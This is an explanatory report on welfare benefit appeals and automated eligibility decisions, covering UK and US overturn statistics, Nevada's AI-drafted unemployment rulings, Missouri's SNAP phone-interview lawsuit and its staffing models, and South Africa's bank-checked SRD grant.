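Hearings took an average of 267 days. A claimant who wins at this stage has spent about 21 months waiting for decisions since she applied, plus the time she took to file each appeal. The queue may be getting longer. Allsup's *As SSA Projects 24% Increase In Pending Disability Hearings* (2026) reports that the agency expected pending hearings to rise from about 281,000 to 349,000 over the fiscal year that ended in September.

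### Is the internal review worth having?

Many American advocates regard reconsideration as a rubber stamp that delays the hearing. Claimants in ten states, including New York, could skip it for about twenty years. The SSA brought it back in 2019 and 2020 without publishing research to support the change, according to the Empire Justice Center. The RECON Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would make reconsideration optional, but it was still in committee in mid-June.

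The 16 percent who win at reconsideration get their benefits without waiting for a judge. Reconsideration also reduces the number of appeals. The IFS estimated that if everyone who asked for a PIP reconsideration had appealed directly instead, the UK tribunal would have received at least three times as many appeals. Some of those people would not have appealed, so the actual increase would have been smaller.

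The review saves everyone time if the people who accept the second refusal have weak cases, but if they have good cases and are too ill or discouraged to go on, it saves the tribunal time while they lose out. The statistics don't show how many people are in each group. If the 41 people in the earlier example who gave up would have won at the same rate as those who appealed, about 27 of them missed out on money that a tribunal would have awarded. If they would have been only half as likely to win, the number is about 13.

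### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Tribunals overturn 67 percent of the PIP decisions they hear, but the department's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that tribunal hearings overturn about 3 percent of all initial decisions. Neither figure is the share of all PIP decisions that are wrong, and the same was true of the reversal rates disputed in *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

The people who appeal are not a random sample. Claimants are more likely to continue if an adviser tells them they have a good case, which raises the overturn rate. The department can lower the rate by changing its decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing, which causes the appeal to lapse. About 19 percent of PIP appeals end this way. These are often the clearest mistakes, but they aren't counted among the decisions the tribunal overturned.

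Tribunals often see evidence that the first official did not have. A specialist's letter may arrive months after the refusal, or the claimant may explain for the first time what happens when she tries to cook or get dressed. A tribunal may therefore overturn a decision that was reasonable on the evidence the official had. One might still call the decision an error if the official should have asked for the letter. American judges can also consider a condition that has worsened since the first decision, whereas UK tribunals must consider the claimant's circumstances as they were when the department decided.

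Some questions, such as whether a claimant can walk 50 metres safely, have no obviously right answer. If a tribunal replaces one reasonable judgment with another, it has not necessarily corrected a mistake.

The SSA warns that success rates for its latest applicants look too high at first, because it processes awards faster than denials. It therefore follows everyone who applied in a given year until their cases are finished, which can take several years.

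An agency could make its overturn rate more useful by recording why it lost each appeal. If most losses came from new medical letters, it could ask for those letters earlier, and if most came from misread files, it could retrain its staff. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE, found no apparent process at the Department for Work and Pensions for understanding why tribunals overturned its decisions so often, or for changing its practice as a result.

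### How 10,000 wrong refusals become 890 corrections

Appeals can have a high overturn rate even when very few wrong decisions are corrected. In a hypothetical example, an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. Of these, 20 percent (2,000) ask for an internal review, and a quarter of the reviews (500) succeed. Of the 1,500 people who lose the review, 40 percent (600) appeal, and 65 percent of them (390) win. In total, 890 of the 10,000 wrong refusals are corrected, or about 9 percent.

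- Internal review: 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,000 requests, and 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 corrections.
- Independent appeal: 1,500 × 0.40 = 600 appeals, and 600 × 0.65 = 390 corrections.
- Total: 500 + 390 = 890.

The tribunal overturns 65 percent of the decisions it sees, yet 9,110 people, or 91 percent, never get the benefit they were entitled to. Most of them, 8,000, did not ask for a review. Changing one assumption at a time shows where improvement would help most:

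| Change | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 890 |
| The tribunal finds for 90% of appellants instead of 65% | 1,040 |
| Half of internal reviews succeed instead of a quarter | 1,260 |
| 80% of those who lose a review appeal, instead of 40% | 1,280 |
| 40% of people ask for a review instead of 20% | 1,780 |

A much better tribunal would help 150 more people, while doubling the number who start the appeal process would help 890 more. The figure in the last row depends on the additional people succeeding as often as the others, which is optimistic if they have not appealed because they are ill or struggle with paperwork. They would also add to the queue. More accurate first decisions would avoid both problems.

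### What stops people from starting

Claimants can challenge a decision only if they know the agency has made one. In the UK, Universal Credit claimants have an online account with a message feed called a journal. *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023), a study for the charity Child Poverty Action Group, found that formal decisions could appear in several places in the account. Monthly payment statements had their own page, but overpayment decisions were files attached to ordinary messages. Nothing marked these messages as more important than a reminder about childcare costs, and claimants could not filter the journal to find them.

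Some claimants could not open the file on their phones. One, whom the researchers call Timothy, received an undated letter telling him to respond "within one month of the date on this letter". Mears and Howes also criticise the department for giving inadequate reasons and inaccurate information about appeal rights.

Universal Credit also depends on wage data that the tax authority sends automatically, so it can produce mistakes like the one in Dana's file. A claimant who disputes the figure is entitled to a decision that she can appeal. But an official may just write in the journal which earnings the department is using, without mentioning an appeal, and the claimant could easily think that the matter is closed.

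In a 2020 case, *PP v SSWP*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, decided that a claimant could appeal without a mandatory reconsideration if the department had not properly notified her that she needed one. But someone who doesn't know she can appeal is unlikely to know about this exception.

The study relies on interviews and examples, so it doesn't show how often notices are defective. It also found advantages in the online account. Advisers liked being able to look through the whole history of a claim, which they previously had to get through long waits on the phone to several departments.

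Even a notice that gives reasons may not contain what the claimant needs. Computer scientists often propose counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have changed the result. Dana might learn that she would have qualified if her income had been $300 lower. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that such explanations are poor at revealing errors in the data. Dana would still not know that the agency had counted wages from a warehouse job she had left. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of changes. If Dana removed those wages and the refusal became an approval, she would know which record to challenge.

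Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, makes a similar proposal after examining 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in several fields. Among finished cases, people with at least some access to the evidence behind the decision succeeded in 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those with none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9 percent). Stewart attributes much of this gap to selection, because lawyers prefer cases they can prove. The comparison has the same weakness as a tribunal's overturn rate, so it does not show that access alone would make so large a difference.

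Deadlines stop other people from appealing. The Department for Work and Pensions used to refuse some late requests for reconsideration and maintain that the claimant then had no right of appeal. Three Upper Tribunal judges ruled in 2017 that this was unlawful, in a case brought by the Child Poverty Action Group and two claimants. Ashmore reported in *Government acted unlawfully by denying benefits appeals, judges rule* that the judges saw a high risk that many vulnerable people "with good claims on the merits will miss time limits". They thought cuts to legal aid and local advice services had made this worse. After the ruling, someone who asked for reconsideration within 13 months could go to the tribunal even if the department rejected their reason for being late.

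People also drop out after they have appealed. The Administrative Justice Council's *Digital Reform and the Tribunal User Experience in the Modernised Tribunal Service* (2026) found that the courts service does not systematically record why. A claimant may withdraw because the department has offered her what she wanted, but she may also be too anxious to face a hearing, or accept a lower offer because she can't afford to wait months for a better one. The Council, which advises on the tribunal system, recommended asking people for their reasons when they withdraw.

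### Representation and the form of the hearing

Northern Ireland, which has its own tribunals, records whether appellants had a representative and what kind of hearing they got. Law Centre NI (2026) published the counts for April 2025 to March 2026. The percentages below are the share of appeals the tribunal allowed, out of those it either allowed or disallowed:

| | All benefits | PIP | Universal Credit |
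|---|---|---|---|
| No representative | 36% | 51% | 22% |
| Representative involved, but not at the hearing | 44% | 54% | 29% |
| Representative at the hearing | 69% | 72% | 61% |
| Oral hearing | 58% | 67% | 44% |
| Decision on the papers | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| In person | 54% | 65% | 38% |
| Remote | 49% | 57% | 37% |

Appellants with a representative at the hearing did much better, even among people appealing about the same benefit. The gap was 21 percentage points for PIP and 39 for Universal Credit. Representatives may know which facts matter under the rules and get the right letter from a doctor, but advice agencies with little time also tend to choose cases they think they can win. The gap is also partly due to the group without a representative including people who had no oral hearing, because appellants do badly when cases are decided on paper.

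Having a representative who did not attend the hearing was associated with a smaller advantage, about 3 points for PIP. Representatives may help by speaking at the hearing, or they may attend when the case is strong. To find out, researchers would have to assign representatives at random among people with similar cases.

American figures have the same problem. About 82 percent of disability claimants have a representative at the hearing, according to Allsup (2026), a company that represents them. Allsup says around 70 percent of its customers win, compared with a national average of 50 percent, and attributes the difference to the way it builds a case. But representatives usually get paid only if the claimant wins, so they have reason to turn away weak cases. Since most people in the national average also had a representative, the comparison doesn't show what would happen to Allsup's customers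 without one.

Claimants also appear to do much better at oral hearings than in decisions made on paper. At a hearing, the panel can ask a claimant to explain an unclear answer on her form, and she can correct a misunderstanding that could lose her the case. But some of the difference may arise because people who ask for a hearing are more confident of winning or more determined to collect evidence.

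The difference between in-person and remote hearings is smaller and harder to interpret. Before rounding, it was 8.5 points for PIP and 1.4 for Universal Credit. The Northern Irish counts include paper decisions in both groups, apparently sorted by how the panel met, and do not separate phone from video. In England and Wales, the courts service does not routinely collect consistent data on how it holds tribunal hearings, so the Administrative Justice Council's working group had to use published hearing lists to get an idea of how many were remote.

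The Council's evidence comes from interviews with judges, staff and advisers. They said remote hearings spare people a journey and make it easier for those with caring responsibilities to take part. They also described technical faults, homes without a private room and difficulty speaking confidentially to a representative in another place. The working group did not interview appellants, and it learned nothing directly about those without an adviser. For a disabled claimant who cannot easily travel, a phone hearing could be much better than no hearing, even if it is worse than meeting the panel in person.

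### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

Delays give tribunals a reason to use AI. During the pandemic, Nevada's weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and a backlog of appeals followed. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes state officials promoting an AI tool as four times quicker, but the tool was not ready for real appeals until 2026.

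In Nevada's unemployment appeals, a state employee called a referee still holds the hearing, where the worker and the employer give evidence. An AI tool built with Google then reviews the transcript and documents, checks them against the law and drafts a ruling, which the referee must approve before it takes effect. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the state would start using the $2.6 million system within weeks. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece there, says it has been rolled out. Claimants cannot opt out, and the piece criticizes the possibility that they might not know AI drafted their ruling.

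The contract requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and officials wanted it to do somewhat better. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. Christopher Sewell, the head of the agency, said both problems had been fixed.

At exactly 90 percent accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 40 percent of those mistakes, as the earlier cost calculation assumed, 60 wrong rulings would still go out. Referees working alone also make mistakes, so the state needs to know their error rate before it can say whether the tool makes rulings better or worse.

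The time savings also depend on the case. Officials said that writing a ruling without AI takes between ten minutes and several hours. The tool takes five minutes to draft one, and a person then takes 10 to 30 minutes to check it. A simple ruling could take longer with the tool, while a three-hour ruling could take about half an hour. The state saves the most time on complicated cases, where careful checking matters most and mistakes in a plausible draft are hardest to find.

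Unlike an official who sees only a file, Nevada's referees have heard the witnesses. They could make better use of this advantage by writing down their own conclusion before opening the AI draft, a method Green considered promising. Agencies should be especially careful with AI at this stage because claimants use appeals to correct the mistakes of earlier software.

UK immigration judges are allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to prepare hearings and write decisions, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. For benefit appeals, the Administrative Justice Council has recommended that the courts service assess AI tools that would sort cases, summarise documents and guide people without a representative. The council wants judges to keep making the decisions.

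### Appeals written with chatbots

Claimants can use AI too. A chatbot could help someone like Dana turn an angry paragraph into a clear statement that she left her job in March and has attached her last payslip. It could also point out a deadline she had overlooked in the letter, though it might get the date wrong.

The evidence so far on people using AI to write appeals comes mostly from related fields. IBTimes UK's *Drivers Using AI to Beat Parking Fines Exposed* describes polished appeals against parking fines that cited invented cases. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* quotes a judge warning people without lawyers to check what AI tells them about the law. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, says that AI-written complaints to public bodies and other organisations have increased dramatically, and that they take up a disproportionate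 amount of staff time because they are longer and may contain irrelevant or inaccurate material.

Invented case law probably matters less in a benefit appeal, where most disputes are about facts and the panel knows the law. An invented symptom or date would do more harm, because a claimant who cannot explain it at the hearing may lose the panel's trust.

The Department for Work and Pensions completed 42 percent more PIP reconsiderations in the quarter to April 2026 than a year before, so many more people became able to appeal. This may explain at least part of the 55 percent rise in UK benefit appeals. The published statistics do not record how people wrote their appeals, so they cannot be used to determine whether chatbots contributed.

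## Missouri court records on applicants who could not get through by phone

Appeals can correct a wrong decision about eligibility, but Missouri refused many people who applied for food aid without assessing whether they were eligible. The state required an interview but relied on an overloaded phone line to conduct it, and refused anyone who had not completed one within 30 days. Some of those refused had spent hours on hold.

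Mary Holmes sued the head of Missouri's Department of Social Services in February 2022 because applicants could not get through by phone. The case, *Holmes v. Knodell*, was renamed *Holmes v. Bax* when the director changed. It made the department's call data public, so readers can see in detail how a human fallback failed.

### How an unanswered call became a refusal

SNAP applicants normally get an interview on the day they apply or an appointment for one. Missouri had a federal waiver that let it instead send a letter telling the applicant to call within five days. If she had not completed the interview by then, a second letter gave her until the thirtieth day after her application. If she missed that deadline too, the state's software automatically denied her application, whether or not she had tried to call, according to the May 2024 ruling in *Holmes v. Knodell* by the U.S. District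 Court for the Western District of Missouri. An experiment in Los Angeles suggests that letting applicants choose when to call can work well, but they must be able to reach someone.

If the queue was already over a set limit, the phone system estimated each new caller's wait and added a margin, which was two hours in May 2023. If the total ran past closing time at 6:00 p.m., the system played a recording and hung up. For example, someone who called at 2:15 p.m. that month with an estimated wait of two hours would have been cut off, because the wait plus the margin ran to 6:15. In the first half of 2023, the system routinely began turning callers away by 2 p.m.

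Limiting the queue can spare callers a long wait that ends at closing time without an answer. But the system offered appointments only to callers in the queue, so the people it turned away did not hear about them. The whole state had 15 phone appointments an hour, and people could also book them for other business. In early 2023 the department changed the recording to suggest the website, the online chat or a local office, and began logging these calls as "redirected" instead of "deflected", but the callers still did not get an interview.

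The department also called most applicants once, the day after it registered their application. If an applicant answered but pressed the key for "no time to talk", the system never called her again. If she pressed the key to start the interview and all the staff were busy, it put her on hold. She could try one of 123 local offices, but 19 had a single employee and another 60 had two.

### Mary Holmes's calls

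Holmes has throat cancer and a chronic lung disease. She had no internet access and no reliable transport. The court's account of her attempts in early 2022 runs as follows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| First week of January | She calls three times to ask for an application form and cannot complete any of the calls |
| January 10 | She pays a relative to drive her to an office, hands in her application and asks for an interview; staff say they are not doing interviews |
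| January 12 | She answers a call from the department but never reaches a person |
| January 13 | She joins the queue behind 472 people and waits two hours without reaching anyone; the system rejects several later calls |
| January 14 | She joins the queue behind 692 people and waits an hour and 37 minutes |
| January 27 and 28 | The system rejects one call; she gives up on another after 14 minutes |
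| February 4 | The system rejects two calls |
| Week of February 7 | She receives a refusal for not completing the interview |

Nobody disputed that she was eligible. Her visit to the office should have gotten her an interview, because the waiver required the department to schedule a face-to-face appointment within five days for anyone who asked.

Denise Davis, who joined the lawsuit later, more than once waited two or three hours on the phone, until fewer than 100 people were ahead of her. She then heard a recording that the department was receiving too many calls, and the system hung up. She also tried the online chat twice, and it sent her back to the phone line. A legal-aid lawyer who called for his clients in August 2023 was 150th in the queue and waited 90 minutes before the system disconnected him.

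The Missouri Independent's *‘Broken system’* reports that the department, in its defence, blamed staff shortages that began during the pandemic. It said it had hired and trained more people, paid overtime and used contractors for Medicaid calls to free up staff. It also argued that completing the interview was "each applicant's responsibility" and pointed out that some of the plaintiffs had hung up. Holmes did hang up on some calls, once after six minutes, but she had also waited for more than an hour and a half on two consecutive days. The software that refused her did not account for the hang-ups or the long waits. Waiting on hold also cost money for people using prepaid phones.

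A few applicants got interviews faster through lawyers. At an early hearing, Judge Douglas Harpool suggested that when applicants could not get an interview, Holmes's lawyers refer them directly to the department's lawyers. By May 2024 they had referred just over three dozen people, and the department had promptly scheduled interviews for them. By comparison, the phone system had turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line in July 2023 alone. Treasure Dowell, who received $1,339 a month to help feed her five children, had called three times a day for nearly a month and had already lost October's benefits when a lawyer referred her. She had an interview within days.

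### The 2024 ruling

The department interviewed Holmes soon after she sued and then argued that the case was over. Harpool let the case continue in May 2022, when the average wait was 56 minutes. According to KCUR (2023), he wondered whether the department would have made any progress without the lawsuit. KCUR's *Missouri's 'unacceptably long' call center wait times for food assistance* (2022) reported that the average wait had risen to more than an hour and a half by August 2022. In 2014 the same department had reprimanded a contractor for waits of more than six minutes.

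On May 9, 2024, Harpool ruled that the department had violated federal food-aid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). He found it arbitrary to refuse everyone on the thirtieth day regardless of their attempts to get an interview. He was reluctant to run the agency, so he asked both sides to propose solutions. He also ordered the department to file monthly figures on wait times, disconnected calls and refusals for missed interviews, with copies to the governor and leading legislators.

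Mediation between the two sides had broken down by February 2025. At a hearing in March, the department said it had asked for more money but that the state had not yet approved any additional staff or technology. At the time, the federal government was still paying half of the programme's administrative costs.

### What share of refusals came from missed interviews?

The published figures show that missed interviews caused a large share of refusals throughout the case, but the figures are hard to compare. They come from the court's documents, from KCUR's *Missouri is still illegally denying food assistance despite court order* and, for September 2025, from the claimants' lawyers in NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025).

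| Month | Missed-interview refusals | Described as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (2024 ruling) | Over 50% | All refusals |
| May 2024 (KCUR) | About 51% | All applications |
| March 2025 (2025 order) | 48.22% | All applications |
| March 2025 (KCUR) | 56% | All applications |
| September 2025 (NCLEJ) | 37% | All refusals |

The last column matters because the same number of missed interviews is a larger share of refusals than of applications. If the department receives 1,000 applications and refuses 500, including 250 for missed interviews, those 250 are 50 percent of refusals but 25 percent of applications. Harpool had ordered the department to report the share of refusals, so some of the figures described as shares of applications may be shares of refusals.

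None of the figures separates applicants who missed the interview because they couldn't get through from those who found work, moved away or decided not to continue. The court did not need that breakdown, since Holmes and Davis could prove from their own records that they had tried to get through.

### The targets set in 2025

In a May 6, 2025 order in *Holmes v. Bax*, Judge Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri wrote that the monthly reports showed "no progress". In March 2025, one caller waited just over six hours for an interview, and the system turned away more than 50,000 calls to the interview line.

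He set two targets. The department had to cut waiting times to no more than 20 minutes for 90 percent of callers, and it could reject no more than 20 percent of all applications for a missed interview. The first target was much looser than the standard the department associated with private call centres, of answering 80 percent of calls within two minutes. The department had estimated that meeting that standard would take about 400 staff working only on interview calls. It had between 200 and 300, who also handled other work.

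The order also barred the department, even if waits stayed long, from rejecting an applicant for a missed interview if she had made "reasonable attempts" to get one. She qualified if the system had turned her away more than once, or if she had twice waited on hold for more than 15 minutes, visited an office after applying, or booked an appointment. Holmes would have met this test on January 13, three days after she applied. The rule would have kept her application open, but she would still have needed an interview to receive food aid.

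The Missouri Independent's *Federal changes delay long-overdue overhaul of Missouri’s troubled safety net systems* reports that callers' average wait for an interview fell from 57 minutes in February 2025 to 23 minutes in October, when 62 percent of them waited no more than 20 minutes. But average waits from July to October were slightly longer than in the same months of 2024, so the improvement since February may have been seasonal.

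It is unclear whether the department met the other target, because NCLEJ's September figure of 37 percent is a share of refusals and the target was 20 percent of applications. If the department refused fewer than 54 percent of applications that month, its missed-interview refusals were within the limit (0.37 × 0.54 ≈ 0.20).

### What survived on appeal

The state appealed, and on August 19, 2026, the Eighth Circuit federal appeals court ruled partly for each side. In *Holmes v. Bax*, Judge Bobby Shepherd (2026) upheld the ruling that the department had violated Holmes's and Davis's right to due process. The state had argued that the two could have asked for a hearing after the refusal. Shepherd wrote that a later hearing is not enough when someone's food is at stake, and that giving applicants real access to an interview would be a comparatively modest burden. Judge James Loken agreed with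 this result but did not join the reasoning.

The disability claim of the third claimant, Andrew Dallas, also survived. Dallas has epilepsy, and in December 2021 he wrote on a form that he could not understand things as other people do and needed help. The department understood this as a request for an accommodation (an adjustment for his disability). In January 2023 it mailed him renewal papers without offering any help, and he called about ten times without reaching anyone. He never lost his benefits, but the court held that failing to accommodate him was itself discrimination. Holmes lost her disability claim because she had not asked for an accommodation or explained why her illnesses required one.

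All the claims under food-aid law failed. The statute requires states to provide "timely, accurate, and fair service", but Shepherd concluded that the provisions the claimants relied on do not give individuals a right to sue. The usual remedy is for the federal government to withdraw funding from the state, which is unlikely to help the state answer more calls.

Empower Missouri, an advocacy group that had sued alongside the claimants, had to leave the case because it lacked standing (the right to bring a case). It had spent $96,000 over three years on problems with the state's food-aid programme, but under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, an organisation cannot gain standing merely by spending money to oppose a policy. Shepherd noted that Empower Missouri did not help applicants with interviews, and contrasted it with a housing charity whose counselling had been disrupted by a landlord's false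 information. A community intermediary that regularly waits on hold with clients might therefore have a better argument for standing.

The state also argued that the individual claimants no longer had a case because they were receiving benefits. It said that elderly and disabled people without earnings did not need another interview at recertification. The court rejected this because the exemption was not in the record and the department had required Dallas to have an interview in 2023.

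Even so, the court vacated Harpool's order, including both targets and the rule on reasonable attempts. Harpool had not considered whether the claimants had an adequate remedy at law, meaning an ordinary legal remedy that would make an injunction unnecessary. The court also found the order too broad, because it changed the system for everyone in the state when only three people had valid claims. It sent the case back to Harpool, who can issue a new injunction only if ordinary remedies are inadequate and must limit it to what those three need.

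An order limited to three people could guarantee each of them an interview at renewal without changing the phone queue. At the April hearing, Judge David Stras had suggested that a narrow order would be enough because a court could punish the state for disobeying it, according to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*. Such an order would protect Holmes. The constitutional ruling is still a useful precedent for other applicants, but they would have to bring their own cases or persuade a court to certify a class action.

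The department's work has grown. KOMU 8's *Missouri SNAP recipients to face new verification requirements Oct. 1* (2026) reports that applicants face new documentation requirements for housing, child care and financial resources. A computer system that would combine food aid with Medicaid will not arrive before 2028. The two programmes currently do not share changes of address, and one person who had updated an address with Medicaid lost food aid because the renewal papers went to the old one. Holmes lost her benefits again during the lawsuit, this time because the department said she had filled in her renewal papers incorrectly.

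### Why so many people were calling

Harpool could order shorter waits, but somebody still had to work out how many staff that would take. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, built a mathematical model of the problem using daily reports from four of the state's call centres between 2021 and 2023. They divide callers into four groups:

- new callers, who are seeking benefits for the first time;
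- redials, from people who hung up or lost the connection and try again hours or days later;
- repeat calls, from people who spoke to someone but still have to supply something, such as a payslip;
- recertification calls, from people who already receive benefits.

Call centre 2 had 52 staff, was open for 540 minutes a day and spent an average of 21.9 minutes on each call. The number of calls it could answer in a day was therefore about

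52 × 540 ÷ 21.9 ≈ 1,282.

About 2,930 calls arrived, and about 1,650 of them went unanswered. In the model, only about 623 of the calls that arrived came from new callers, and the other 2,300 or so came from people who had been in touch before. If each new caller had needed only one call, 26 staff could have handled them all.

A simpler example shows how redials build up. Suppose 100 new people call each day, the centre can answer 60 calls, and three-quarters of the people who don't get through try again the next day. On the first day 40 people fail to get through and 30 of them call back, so the centre receives 130 calls on the second day. The number keeps rising until it levels off at 220 calls a day. The centre's phone records then show 160 missed calls a day, 120 from people who will try again and 40 from people who give up for good.

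### Why one formula recommends 125 staff and the other 194

Managers often use a formula called Erlang-A to decide how many staff a call centre needs. It assumes that callers who hang up never return, which is reasonable for a shop whose customers can go elsewhere. Federal guidance on food-aid call centres mentions the formula but says its assumptions may not hold for these centres.

Erlang-A treats the 2,930 daily calls at centre 2 as fixed. Answering all of them would keep 119 people busy all day (2,930 × 21.9 ÷ 540), and the formula gives 125 as the number of staff needed to bring the average wait below one minute. The model of Daw and colleagues gives 194 for the same target. That many staff could answer about 4,780 calls a day, far more than were arriving.

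Daw and colleagues emphasise redials in explaining the difference. But redials should mostly disappear once people get through on their first attempt, so they cannot account for 4,780 calls. The additional calls come from people who have already got through. Someone who reaches an interviewer may have to call again about a missing document, and once she is approved she has to come back for every renewal. When the centre is overloaded, many people never get approved, so they never make these later calls. If 194 staff are just enough, each new applicant makes between seven and eight calls over her whole time in the programme (4,780 ÷ 623). Erlang-A leaves out the later calls.

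In an overloaded centre, the model's main equation can be written as

people lost per day = new callers − (answered calls × *s* × *r*),

where *s* is the share of answered calls that complete an application or renewal, and *r* is the share of approved people who leave the programme before their next renewal. If 194 staff are just enough to lose nobody, *s* × *r* must be about 0.13. This would be the case if, for example, 65 percent of calls finished the job and 20 percent of people left before each renewal.

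In the equation, halving the length of a call doubles the number of answered calls, just as doubling the staff would. But if rushed calls are half as likely to finish the job, *s* falls by half and the centre gains nothing. Daw and colleagues estimate that centre 2 could bring waits under two minutes with 50 more people and calls half as long. Without more staff, calls would have to be 75 percent shorter, or about five and a half minutes. The department's recording told applicants to allow 20 to 30 minutes for an interview, so a cut that large seems unrealistic unless most of the questions are asked outside the call.

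### How far to trust the model

The four centres give the model very different amounts of support. In this table, the number of calls each centre can answer comes from the same calculation as before, and the recommendations are for an average wait below one minute:

| Centre | Staff | Calls it can answer | Calls arriving | Average wait | Erlang-A recommends | Daw and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
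| 1 | 32.5 | 844 | 228 | 4 min | 13 | 52 |
| 2 | 52 | 1,282 | 2,932 | 39 min | 125 | 194 |
| 3 | 72 | 880 | 2,397 | 46 min | 203 | 217 |
| 4 | 51 | 615 | 712 | 2 min | 58 | 58 |

Centre 1 could answer almost four times as many calls as it received, so it does not look overloaded, yet under the model it would still need about 20 more people. Daw and colleagues' most striking result, that Erlang-A staffing levels can be up to 84 percent too low, comes from this centre. The figure of 228 calls is also doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives the four centres' average daily volumes as roughly 700, 2,500, 3,100 and 6,800. At centres 3 and 4 the two methods give nearly the same results. The evidence for a large correction therefore comes mainly from centre 2.

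The number of new callers at centre 2 is an estimate, because the department's reports count calls without identifying callers. Daw and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how many people call back and chose the number of new callers that best reproduced the recorded waits. They had good reason to believe that people redial, since Holmes and the others did. They also found that call volume on a given day was related to volume one or two days and seven to nine days earlier. Redials could cause this pattern, but so could a week of staff absences or a large batch of letters.

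The model also seems to overestimate how many people give up. With 52 staff, the equation gives 623 people joining each day and about 456 leaving for good because they cannot get through, either when they first apply or at a later renewal. Some of those who leave would have been interviewed in person or when the department called them, but the model includes neither route.

Daw and colleagues also assume that people renew every six months, but the appeals court described recertification in Missouri as typically annual. If it is annual, the model includes too many renewal calls and its estimate of 194 staff is too high. Halving the number of renewals can reduce the staff needed by half at most, so with everything else unchanged the number needed would be between 97 and 194. The paper suggests that yearly renewals could bring waits under two minutes without new staff, but this does not fit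 its own equation, because centre 2 had only 52 staff, fewer than the minimum of 97.

These problems make 194 a poor hiring target, but they don't make it reasonable to assume that people who need food will hang up and never call again. The department could resolve much of the uncertainty by counting redials. Its phone system prompts callers to the interview line for a case number or Social Security number, and the court record gives the length of some of Holmes's calls to the second. Before refusing an applicant on the thirtieth day, the software could use the same records to check whether she had tried to call.

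## Evidence on online-only applications and digital identity checks

South Africa accepts applications for its Social Relief of Distress grant only online, unlike Missouri, where Mary Holmes could hand in her application at an office but then could not get an interview. The grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to about 8 million adults with little or no income. Software checks their bank accounts every month, and anyone who appeals against a refusal may not submit new evidence.

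### How the South African grant works

The government introduced the grant in May 2020, early in the covid pandemic, when the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) had to reach millions of people without meeting them. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) describes it as the country's first large-scale, fully digital grant programme. *SASSA gets about 80,000 new SRD grant applications each month* (Damons, 2025) reported that 17.4 million people had applied by February 2025. The original rules let people apply electronically or by any other available method, but since April 2022 the rules have allowed only electronic applications. Claimants of South Africa's other means-tested grants can still apply in person with help from SASSA's staff.

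An applicant enters her identity and bank details and answers questions about how she supports herself and how much money she received last month, including gifts. The software then searches for her in government records of salaries, tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and other grants. These records can be badly out of date, because tax information can lag by 18 months and employers don't always report that someone has left. Brenton van Vrede, who manages SASSA's grant operations, admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded", according to May's *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*, an investigation for the group Open Secrets.

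To get more recent information, SASSA sends the banks a file of names each month. The banks add up all the money that entered each account in the previous month and report whether the total was above R624, the income limit. This can be much better evidence for someone who lost her job eight months ago but still appears in the unemployment-insurance records. But the total does not show where the money came from or what it was for.

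Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, had received the grant since 2021. In January 2023, SASSA refused to renew it because the bank check had found other income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial.

When people complained that a bank result was wrong, SASSA's technicians asked the bank's technicians whether the program had made a mistake. Van Vrede said it hardly ever had, since it only adds up deposits. He may well be right about the addition, but checking it again would not have answered Sibya's complaint that burial money should not count.

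Transfers within a family can count twice. If a man earns R1,000 from casual work and sends R700 of it to his sister for food they share, the check counts R1,000 for him and R700 for her. Both lose the grant, although only R1,000 came into the household. If he had bought the food himself, she would have qualified. The opinion piece *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa, 2026) argues that without human review, the checks miss the context of informal livelihoods like these.

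The National Treasury defends counting gifts and loans because the grant is meant to meet a need in a particular month. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* gives an example from the Treasury's court papers, in which someone who gets a R1,000 gift one month and nothing the next should qualify only in the second month. If her income were averaged, it would be R500 a month, which is below the limit, and she would receive R740 over the two months instead of R370. The rule is defensible for emergency relief. But the Treasury also says that income means money an applicant "can use in a given month to survive", and money for an undertaker, which the bank total includes, doesn't obviously meet that definition.

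### Appeals that repeat the same check

Refused applicants have 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. The regulations bar them from submitting evidence that they did not give SASSA when they applied, and the application form has nowhere to upload anything extra. The government's lawyer explained in court that the tribunal then checks information from the databases. Sibya could have appealed, but she could not have submitted a funeral receipt to explain the deposit.

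Appeals used to be more useful. SASSA first tried bank checks on people who had appealed after government databases counted against them, so an appeal could catch an outdated record by using different evidence from the first decision. Appeals lost this advantage when SASSA made the bank check part of the first decision.

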